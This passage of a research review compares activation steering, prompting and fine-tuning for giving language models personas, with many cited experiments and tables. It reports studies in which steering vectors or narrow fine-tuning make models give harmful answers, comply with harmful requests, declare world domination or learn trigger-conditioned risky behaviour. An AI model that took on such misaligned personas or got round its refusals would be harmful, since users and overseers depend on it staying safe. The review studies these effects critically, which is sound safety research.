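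Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. They argue that neuroticism is a general tendency that a vector can strengthen, whereas playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life. If they are right, steering does more than insert vocabulary, and its failures come from missing information.

Bas and Novak's evidence doesn't establish that steering changes dispositions. They describe these traits as changing how the model speaks, which is closer to a lexical effect than to a disposition. They didn't measure choices separately from text, and judge ratings can rise while choices move the other way, as with Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector. The comparison also lacks an unsteered score. Assistants already tend to come across as agreeable and conscientious, so a high personality score may not mean steering added much.

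The relevance scores are a further reason for doubt. Average relevance across all behaviors was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 and about 88. Steered answers often left the user's question unanswered and only expressed the trait. A neurotic person asked for a recipe might worry about the oven, but would probably still give the recipe. We would expect a lexical effect to produce the trait whether or not it fits the question, although the average doesn't show how relevant the answers were for personality traits alone.

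Low coherence may also have inflated some scores, because a model that no longer responds coherently to the question will make false statements even if it has no particular tendency to invent things. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and Bas and Novak take gaps of this kind as evidence of a readily accessible tendency. Steering in a random direction as a control would show how much of the difference came from disruption alone.

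The claim about knowledge is also too strong. Llama already has facts about Marie Curie in its weights, so a vector only has to make the model use them. Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge's toll when asked how to spend $10, which shows that steering can draw on factual knowledge. A persona vector may do this less well than a prompt containing Curie's name, because experimenters make the vector by averaging over many answers. Averaging keeps what the answers have in common, such as tone, and weakens facts that appear in only a few.

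Bas and Novak's results complicate the division between traits and identities. When they varied the steering strength, archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, and did so at modest strengths. The ranking of the categories therefore depends partly on the steering strength used to compare them. Archetypes such as pirates also have very distinctive vocabulary, so they should have been easier to steer toward if steering only inserted vocabulary. Their poor average score suggests that even a lexical effect isn't always easy to produce.

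How a trait is spread through the text may matter as much as whether the trait requires knowledge. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward 36 writing styles. In both models, steering worked well for bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone. It worked badly for rhyme, screenplays and conditional sentences.

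Rhyme requires no biographical knowledge, but it matters mostly at the ends of lines, so a vector that pushes equally at every token is poorly suited to producing it. Such a vector is better suited to formality, which can affect almost any word. This could also explain some of Bas and Novak's results, since a nervous tone can run through a whole answer but a fact about radium belongs in one place.

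Subbiah and colleagues also found that vectors interfere with each other. When they combined two, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all. An identity such as Marie Curie combines a way of speaking with a profession and a life story, so it may be hard to capture in one vector for a similar reason. But the study had no prompting baseline, so it doesn't show how much better a prompt would have handled the same combinations.

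### Prompting, LoRA and steering side by side

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, LoRA and steering on the Big Five traits. The prompts showed the model examples of all five traits before asking for one. A classifier scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers expressed the intended trait. The researchers also measured accuracy on the MMLU exam while each persona was active.

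The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the change in trait score, then the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Trait | Prompting | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91, −6 | +0.78, 0 | +0.64, −14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50, −7 | +0.97, −13 | +0.44, −45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97, −8 | +0.95, −15 | +0.50, −25 |
| Openness | +0.24, −7 | +0.21, −9 | +0.10, −3 |
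| Conscientiousness | +0.81, −7 | +0.78, +1 | +0.29, −43 |

Steering produced the weakest trait in every row, and the largest loss of accuracy in every row except openness, where it barely affected the trait either. It therefore ranks last here, although Handa and colleagues describe it as a middle ground between the other methods. LoRA's average loss on MMLU in this model was about 7 points, the same as for prompting, although they describe LoRA as damaging to the model's abilities.

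After losing 45 points on a four-choice exam, a model this small probably scores below the 25 percent it could get by guessing. It had most likely stopped giving usable answers, so the agreeableness the classifier found came from a model that could barely function. Steering toward agreeableness also shifted the model's score on a social bias test by 29.7 points, while prompting for the same trait shifted it by 0.3.

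Some of the steering vectors' weakness may come from the texts used to compute them. The high-trait answers came from an existing dataset and the low-trait ones from GPT-4.1 Mini, so subtracting one set from the other would capture differences between the sources as well as differences in personality. LoRA had an advantage because it was trained on the dataset that supplied the test questions and could have picked up that dataset's style. Handa and colleagues report steering results only for Gemma-2-2B, so the three-way comparison covers one small model.

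In a different test, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared open-ended answers in pairs. Prompting with a few examples won most often, followed by steering at selected layers and then two kinds of fine-tuning. Whether steering beats fine-tuning therefore depends on the setup, but prompting remains hard to beat when people compare the text the methods produce.

### Lost accuracy

A persona shouldn't make a model much worse at answering exam questions, since someone can be funny and still do algebra. A large drop in exam scores suggests that steering is disrupting the model as well as changing its character, which makes any change in its choices harder to interpret.

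Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured these losses for Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. The user describes a behavior, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse-autoencoder components that distinguish them and changes their values. This method differs somewhat from adding a mean-difference vector. The researchers used it to steer two Llama models toward 14 behaviors, including humor, empathy and formality, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

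The 8-billion-parameter model answered 66 percent of the questions correctly with a simple prompt for the behavior and 46 percent with Auto Steer. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 87 percent correctly with the prompt and 73 percent with Auto Steer. On a coherence scale from 1 to 5, the smaller model scored 4.6 with prompting and 2.2 with Auto Steer, and the larger model scored 4.9 and 3.9, respectively.

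Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did. The prompts raised the behavior score only from 2.78 to 2.98 in the smaller model and from 3.09 to 3.11 in the larger one, so prompting may have preserved accuracy partly because it had so little effect. A fairer comparison would strengthen the prompt until it produced as much humor or empathy as steering did, then compare the accuracy of the two methods.

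The losses were worst for behaviors that exam answers don't normally show. Steering the smaller model toward humor cut its accuracy to 32 percent, and steering it to be educational and accessible cut it to 25 percent, no better than guessing. Being educational shouldn't keep a model from answering exam questions, so the steering itself probably did the damage, not the trait. Some of the loss was due to formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice as instructed.

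Combining Auto Steer with a prompt changed the smaller model's behavior more than either did alone, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. In the larger model, the combination had less effect than Auto Steer alone. The formula may not apply here, since it failed at high steering strengths in simpler tests, and Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default strength.

Other experiments found much smaller losses in ability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that its vectors typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by less than 5 percent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, while large strengths made open-ended text worse. Steering therefore doesn't have to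 make a model much less capable, but raising the strength until the persona is obvious may also weaken the model's abilities.

Steering for less time can reduce the damage to a model's general abilities. Zhu and Zhu added vectors only for a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the intended effect while preserving more of the model's general abilities than steering at every token did. Sometimes steering a single token was enough. The method also influenced the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Brief steering resembles prompting more closely than constant steering does, because a prompt also comes before the answer and affects what follows. Its trade-off between control and ability was competitive with prompting's.

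## Does a steered trait spread to unrelated situations as a fine-tuned one does?

A steered trait can spread at least as widely as a fine-tuned one. In several experiments, steering made a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics more often than fine-tuning did. Researchers have mostly measured this spread by having a judge score text or by counting how often a model complies with harmful requests. These measures show how widely steering affects a model's answers, but they are weaker evidence that the model has acquired a disposition.

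### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on many other topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

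This makes emergent misalignment a useful test case for steering. A vector that only favored the vocabulary of its source would bring programming terms into unrelated conversations, but it wouldn't make a model praise dictators. If a vector with a narrow source has effects as broad as those of fine-tuning, it must carry more than the vocabulary of that source. It could still favor menacing words in general, so broad effects don't rule out a change in vocabulary alone.

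Even the fine-tuned models give misaligned answers only some of the time. Betley and colleagues found that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 percent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Later studies mostly copy their scoring. A judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

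### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations differently at every token, but in some cases it does much the same thing as steering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examined versions of Gemma 3 12B fine-tuned with a LoRA on a single layer. One version had learned to choose risky options, and others had learned about a city or a mathematical function that the training data identified only by a code name.

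A LoRA calculates what to add from the model's current activations, so its additions could vary with the text. The researchers took a LoRA trained on risky choices and compared its additions at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along a single line, so the LoRA was adding much the same vector in both texts. This would explain how narrow training can have broad effects, since the change is active even when the topic doesn't match the training data.

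Steering vectors trained directly on the same data generalized to new kinds of question at least as well as the LoRAs did. This held for cities and functions as well as for risk. Repeated training runs on the same function produced vectors that had little in common, so steering a model in quite different directions can produce similar behavior.

A constant vector can even produce behavior that depends on context. In another task, a model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and avoid them otherwise. The researchers added a trained vector whether or not the trigger was present, and the model was still almost perfectly accurate on new examples. The later attention layers presumably combined the vector with the trigger. But neither the vector nor a LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger, so the learning did not generalize in that case.

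These experiments covered a few simple tasks in one model and did not involve emergent misalignment. They also suggest that a steered trait's appearance across many topics is weaker evidence of a disposition than it seems. A vector added at every token should have some effect on every topic, so the test of a disposition is whether that effect suits the topic.

### Training shifts along persona vectors

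If a fine-tuned trait resembles a steered one, fine-tuning should move the model's activations along the matching persona vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced persona vectors, found that this movement correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on data with no harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers to over 60 percent after training on the most wrong ones. They then had each fine-tuned model answer 50 neutral questions and compared its activations with the original model's. The shift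 was largest along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and it grew as the training answers became more wrong.

The models wrote their own answers to the neutral questions, so part of the shift could come from those answers being more dishonest or overconfident. A correlation also doesn't show that the persona vector caused the behavior.

In another experiment, they taught the model twelve false facts in two ways. One dataset instructed it to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, while the other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The first produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But when the original model processed the two datasets, its activations matched the persona vectors about equally well. The matches reflected the falsehoods in both datasets but didn't predict which would produce more misalignment. Predicting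 misalignment from training data is a different task from measuring a shift after training, but the result is a reason to test persona directions by intervening on them.

### A persona direction from identical text

Nadaf ran such interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions extracted before any misalignment training. The model generated an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processed it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Nadaf subtracted the answer's activations under the cautious prompt from those under the reckless prompt. The answer's tokens were identical in both passes, unlike in the persona-vector method.

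Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, four directions captured the main differences between the two readings. These directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors formed by combining them. The subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 would mean they were identical, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the answer was about medicine or code.

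Nadaf checked whether the shared persona core was only a writing style by repeating the extraction with prompts that varied style or topic instead of character. About 82 percent of the persona core lay outside the style core, and about 90 percent outside the topic core. The overlap with style was still far above chance, so the method had picked up some style as well.

Holding the answer fixed still leaves some lexical influence. Activations at each token also encode the model's predictions about the next word, and after a description of a reckless speaker, the model will assign higher probability to reckless words. The style comparison doesn't test for this. But fixing the answer does rule out the simpler explanation that the vector captures only the words reckless and cautious speakers have already written.

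Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activations or added a vector from it. The table compares each result with its control.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Remove it from an already fine-tuned model while it answers | Fell by about a third | Almost no change with a random subspace |
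| Prevent weight updates along the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the restriction |
| Add a vector from the subspace to the original model at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector of the same length |

The last result bears most directly on steering, because the model had not been trained on bad advice. The steering vector came from the contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker. At strengths that left at least 98 percent of answers coherent, steering led the model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and at the highest of these strengths it did so more often than fine-tuning had. At still higher strengths, coherence collapsed.

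The removal results are harder to interpret. With the subspace removed, fine-tuning no longer taught the model to give even the bad advice in its training data, and its score for this narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0. Misalignment may have failed to spread because the model never learned the narrow behavior in the first place. Removing the subspace may also have left the model unable to represent any bad character. A harmless fine-tune still worked after the same removal, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence, because the score for narrow behavior came from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

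The random control also matched the persona subspace only in the number of directions removed, not in how much the model was using them. A random subspace usually contains little of what a model is representing, so removing it does less damage. Nadaf did rule out one kind of damage, the loss of a direction linked to the model's default assistant character. The persona subspace overlapped with that direction, but misalignment still fell to zero when the removal spared it.

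Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, which suggests that the trained persona also affected the output in other ways. Removal at that stage may instead have been a weaker intervention. In either case, the injected and trained personas may share a mechanism without being identical.

Nadaf proposes that the trait spreads because the model treats bad training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about money too, so the model comes to represent the speaker as reckless in general. The alternative is that training for one task disturbs directions that also affect other tasks. In support of the first explanation, Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose did. This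 held for 69 percent of the test questions, but the difference was small.

After full training, the judge's scores were in the opposite order. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version. This model's answers therefore did not reproduce the control result that originally suggested intent matters. All of Nadaf's results come from that one 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA.

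### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* by adding a vector from a fine-tuned model to the original model. They fine-tuned models on insecure code with LoRA, then ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the same 6,000 coding requests. They left out the answers, so the vector, which was the average difference in activations, reflected how each model processed the requests rather than what it wrote.

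They added this difference to the original model while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. Then they measured how often it gave coherent, harmful answers to harmful requests. A judge also scored the harmful answers from 0 to 100 on how much unrequested code-related content they contained. The table shows results on StrongREJECT, one of two benchmarks they used.

| Model | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, steered | Code content, fine-tuned | Code content, steered |
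|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 44.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 40.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 40.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 50.0 | 8.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, and the steered answers contained less leftover code. The other benchmark gave the same ordering. If the vectors mainly carried the vocabulary of their training data, code should have appeared more often in the steered answers. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also increased harmful answers.

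The comparison of code content isn't entirely fair, because the steered model returned to normal after a few tokens and so had less opportunity to insert code than a fine-tuned model, which remains altered throughout its answer. Some scores are also based on very few answers. On the benchmark's 313 requests, the fine-tuned Llama model gave only two harmful answers and the fine-tuned Gemma model gave six.

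Because the vector was switched off early, it could not have directly raised the probability of harmful words throughout the answer. It may have worked by changing the opening, since a model that begins by agreeing to a request tends to continue. It may also have changed how the model processed the request. Applying the vector only while the model reads the prompt would help separate these possibilities.

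Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not produce a comparable increase. This control matters because Korznikov and colleagues (2025), as Cao and colleagues recount, found that even random vectors can make models refuse less often. The effect also depended on steering strength. In one test with Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 percent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, but only because the model could no longer write coherently.

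### Compliance and hostility

A model that complies with harmful requests may have stopped refusing without taking on a hostile persona. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, for example, had this effect on the default assistant. Cao and colleagues cite later work by Betley and colleagues, which distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak. An emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving hostile answers to open-ended questions.

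Cao and colleagues found an increase in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested. But refusal is the expected response in every category, so a vector that weakened refusal and changed no other behavior could have produced all 16 increases.

Open-ended questions test hostility better because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and used sparse autoencoders to find components that had become more active. They then took versions of the models fine-tuned only on good advice and steered them with components that seemed related to traits such as deception or sarcasm.

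About a fifth of these components produced misalignment. Steering the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, three components also produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Components chosen at random from those that had become more active almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect depended on which component the researchers steered.

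The 62 percent figure is the best result from a search over many components and strengths, so it shows what steering can do rather than its typical effect. In the answers behind that figure, the model also seems to be partly playing a role. It called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The component was most active on prompts that try to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, so it may have made the model play a familiar kind of villain, much as the Golden Gate Bridge component made Claude speak as if it were the bridge.

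Different components produced different characters. In Gemma 2, one led the model to declare world domination, another to set rigid rules for how men and women should behave, and a third to give speeches meant to rally a crowd. A single misalignment rate therefore combines several traits. Vetter and colleagues also scored only what the models wrote, so the rate can't show whether any of these characters would make harmful choices.

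### Whether steering borrows what training built

Cao and colleagues' vector is the average change that fine-tuning made to a model's activations. One could object that the vector only copies a disposition that training had already created, so the trait spreads to unrelated situations in the steered model only because it did so in the fine-tuned one.

Vectors from models without the harmful fine-tuning, such as Nadaf's, weaken this objection. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used the persona-vector method to build another such vector in the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, then added it to that same model. Up to 11.5 percent of the model's answers to Betley and colleagues' questions became misaligned. Random vectors of the same length had a significantly smaller effect.

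Drake and Eberstadt also built a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, by subtracting its activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. When they added this vector to the instruction-tuned model at a matching strength, none of its 800 answers was misaligned. The vector had a small effect in the base version, which had received no assistant training. So a vector taken from a fine-tuned model is not needed to produce broad misalignment and does not always produce it.

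A weaker form of the objection remains, because Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt extracted their vectors from models that had already had assistant training. That training might have created the reckless or hostile character as something for the assistant to avoid. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such characters form earlier. It extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B at various points in pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text, and the early vectors could still steer the finished assistant.

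Steering therefore seems to use representations from earlier training, but fine-tuning seems to use them too. The objection shows that a vector doesn't create a character from nothing, but not that steered behavior is shallower than fine-tuned behavior.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not always produce the same kind of persona either. Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights. On Qwen2.5-32B, the method mattered a lot for insecure code but hardly at all for bad medical advice.

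| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% misaligned | 0.3% misaligned |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% misaligned | 22.1% misaligned |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% misaligned | 1.0% misaligned |

Training with a small LoRA and full fine-tuning both taught the model to write some insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small LoRA has too little capacity to learn this skill separately, so training strengthens an existing misaligned persona instead. Full fine-tuning, in their account, has enough capacity to learn the skill without the persona. Bad medical advice is openly harmful and may be more closely related to that persona, so training on it could strengthen the persona with either method.

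The results with larger LoRAs are consistent with this account. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4 percent with the smallest LoRA to 1.3 percent with the largest. But the larger LoRAs also fitted the training data more closely, so size may not be the only cause. The pattern didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misalignment stayed low at every LoRA size. Even in the 32-billion-parameter model, one of five LoRA training runs of the instruction-tuned version produced almost no misalignment.

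On the answers used to construct the misalignment direction, LoRA training on insecure code shifted activations toward that direction, while full fine-tuning shifted them away from it. On a separate set of answers, both methods shifted the instruction-tuned model's activations away from it, but full fine-tuning shifted them further. The difference between the methods is therefore more reliable than whether either method shifts activations toward or away from misalignment.

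Other experiments suggest that a single vector captures only part of a trained persona. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers fell from about 21 to 10 percent. Removing the vector found with the persona-vector method did not reduce them. That vector could produce misaligned answers in an ordinary model, but the fine-tuned model didn't seem to rely on it.

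Steering during training had even less predictable effects. Drake and Eberstadt added the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers 0.5 percent of the time, the same as without steering. When they subtracted the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent. They suggest that training compensated by pushing the model further toward the persona. Nadaf's removal during training had the opposite effect, but it eliminated the directions completely, so training could not compensate in the same way.

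Studies also disagree about whether different kinds of bad data lead to the same persona. Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from four kinds of data. After correcting for the tendency of activations to point in similar directions regardless of content, they found cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 between the different kinds, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training on the same data. The two studies used different measures, so their findings may not conflict, but the findings make it risky to speak of a single "evil" direction.

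### How predictably a trait spreads

The spread of a fine-tuned trait can follow a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then tested them in others. They found an approximately straight-line relationship after converting each rate to a position on the normal curve:

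*z*ₒᵤₜ = *c* + *s* · *z*ᵢₙ

Here *z*ᵢₙ represents how often the trait appears in the training domain and *z*ₒᵤₜ how often it appears in another, on a scale where 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. The slope, *s*, is how much *z*ₒᵤₜ rises when *z*ᵢₙ rises by 1. If *c* is −0.5 and *s* is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50, 84 or 98 percent of the time will give unsafe cooking advice about 31, 50 or 69 percent of the time, respectively.

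For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. Sycophancy appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain, while unsafe advice usually spread less. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes. Drake and Eberstadt found a large difference between the two methods only with insecure code, and found that both spread misalignment from bad medical advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their unsafe models on openly bad advice, so the two studies may not conflict.

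Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread by training only the later layers. When they trained models on medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. They also steered Qwen2.5-14B with vectors from a model fine-tuned on unsafe advice. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Steering and fine-tuning at the same layer therefore seem to spread a trait differently, though the steering slopes were noisy, especially at layers where the vector had little effect.

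Based on the formula, it would be fairer to compare how far each method spreads a trait than how much misalignment it produces overall. An experimenter could adjust steering and fine-tuning until both made a model give unsafe medical advice equally often, then compare the model's advice about cooking and security under each method. Because the trait would be equally strong in medical advice, a difference in the other areas would show that one method spreads it further.

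Even a predictable effect may not carry over to every setting. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompted personas in seven pairs of models, each a base model and its trained version, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how this changed the probabilities the model gave to two possible answers.

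Zhou and colleagues then asked how training had changed the effect of each attribute. In OLMo-3, for example, training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. Separate adjustments for each attribute and task predicted answers to new questions better than a single adjustment for all of them. But the adjustments that worked for one model added little when applied to another. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful, although changing only the examples often did not. The researchers suggest that persona effects may be predictable in one setting without carrying over to others.

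Adding other information about the persona made an even larger difference. In base models, a single trait inserted into a full character profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had on its own. The trait may have interacted with the rest of the character, or the longer prompt may have made it less prominent.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test steering, and a vector added at every token can't get lost in a long prompt in the same way. But most steering experiments also test a trait in a model that has no other character to play. To see whether a steered trait persists when a model plays a detailed character, an experimenter could add the same caution vector with and without the character, then compare how much the model's gambling changes.

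## Does a steered trait hold up under pressure and last after steering stops?

A steered trait often persists when the model is instructed to drop it, partly because an instruction can't remove the vector. Once the experimenter stops adding the vector, the trait may disappear immediately or linger. If it lingers, the cause has to be the text already written or the activations stored for that text. Fine-tuned personas hold up better, though most of the evidence is about how a model's answers read rather than the choices it makes.

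### Telling a persona to stop

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave 11 personas to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, loving and misaligned assistants. Each began as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers turned each list into a persona in four ways:

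- For prompting, they put the list in the system prompt.
- For steering, they built a vector from answers written with and without that prompt, and added it across the middle three quarters of the layers.
- For distillation, they trained a LoRA to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to the small model's ordinary ones.
- For full character training, they followed distillation with a second stage, called introspection. The model trained on 10,000 texts in which it had described its own character and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself.

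Every version of the model answered 500 prompts, first unchanged and then with each of eight added instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model had. A persona counted as having survived if the classifier still identified it correctly when an instruction was added.

Prompted personas broke most easily and often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas held up best on average, and they held up better with the introspection stage than with distillation alone.

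The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because one of the eight instructions is to ignore earlier instructions about style. A prompted persona is such an instruction, so a model that drops it is doing as it was told. The steered and fine-tuned models had no such instruction to ignore, and a user's message can't switch off a vector or undo training, so some of their robustness is automatic.

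Qwen, however, lost its personas while the vector was still on, so the added instruction must have outweighed the vector. Weak steering is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen's steered answers were also the least coherent compared with its fine-tuned ones. The table shows how often a judge model found the fine-tuned version's answer more coherent than a steered or prompted one.

| Fully trained version compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
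|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the in-character answers used for training, so it may have favored text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models as judges risks this kind of circularity. They also set the steering strengths by hand, and better-chosen strengths might have preserved more coherence.

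A more basic problem is that the classifier may have been recognizing vocabulary. It was trained on ordinary answers produced by all four methods, so its training data included examples of steered sarcasm from each model. In one example, steered Llama answered a question about vaccines in capital letters, then ran dozens of words together with hyphens. A classifier could label that "sarcastic" even if the model had kept none of the attitude behind sarcasm. The test also recorded no choices, so it can't show whether more than the personas' wording survived.

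### Revealed preferences

A second measure in the same study comes closer to testing which traits the model chooses. Maiya and colleagues drew two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". They told the model to adopt one of them for the conversation without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge decided which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 answers to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess, for each trait. A trait's rating rises when the model picks it over another.

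Training raised the ratings of the traits each persona called for and lowered those of their opposites. The loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing both lowered the rating of arrogance, while the misaligned persona made the model more argumentative and less remorseful. Elo ratings are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise, but these need not be the opposites, and the lists of statements had concentrated on the desired traits. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

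This is better evidence of a broad change in character than a classifier's label, because it covers many traits that nobody trained directly. But it is still a judgment about style, so a model that had only picked up gentle vocabulary would also seem to choose "supportive" over "pedantic" every time.

Maiya and colleagues report these preferences only for trained models, although they also had versions of the same personas produced by steering. Gilg and colleagues measured preferences under steering, but between tasks instead of traits, and with a vector for how much the model favors a task. Adding that vector to only one of the two tasks shifted preferences about half as much as adding it to one and subtracting it from the other.

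With a steered model, the trait version would be informative only for pairs that leave out the steered trait and its near-synonyms. Under a sarcasm vector, a model would probably sound sarcastic whichever trait it had picked, so the result for any pair containing "sarcastic" would be known in advance.

### Too much steering

Turning up the steering strength can make a trait sturdier, but only up to a point. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 in their comparison of 50 behaviors. The trait score rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. A fixed bonus to a word's logit only ever makes that word more likely, so the trait score presumably declined because the rest of the text became too incoherent for a judge to detect the trait.

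Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, offers a geometric account of this damage, based on steering with the output of a single neuron. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the stream, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters is therefore how far the push turns the stream toward the steering vector. If the two start out perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the steered stream and the vector is

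cos θ = *g* / √(1 + *g*²)

where *g* is the length of the push divided by the length of the stream. A push half as long as the stream gives a cosine of 0.45, one of equal length gives 0.71, and one twice as long gives 0.89. As the cosine nears 1, the stream points the same way whatever the prompt was, and the model has little left to answer from.

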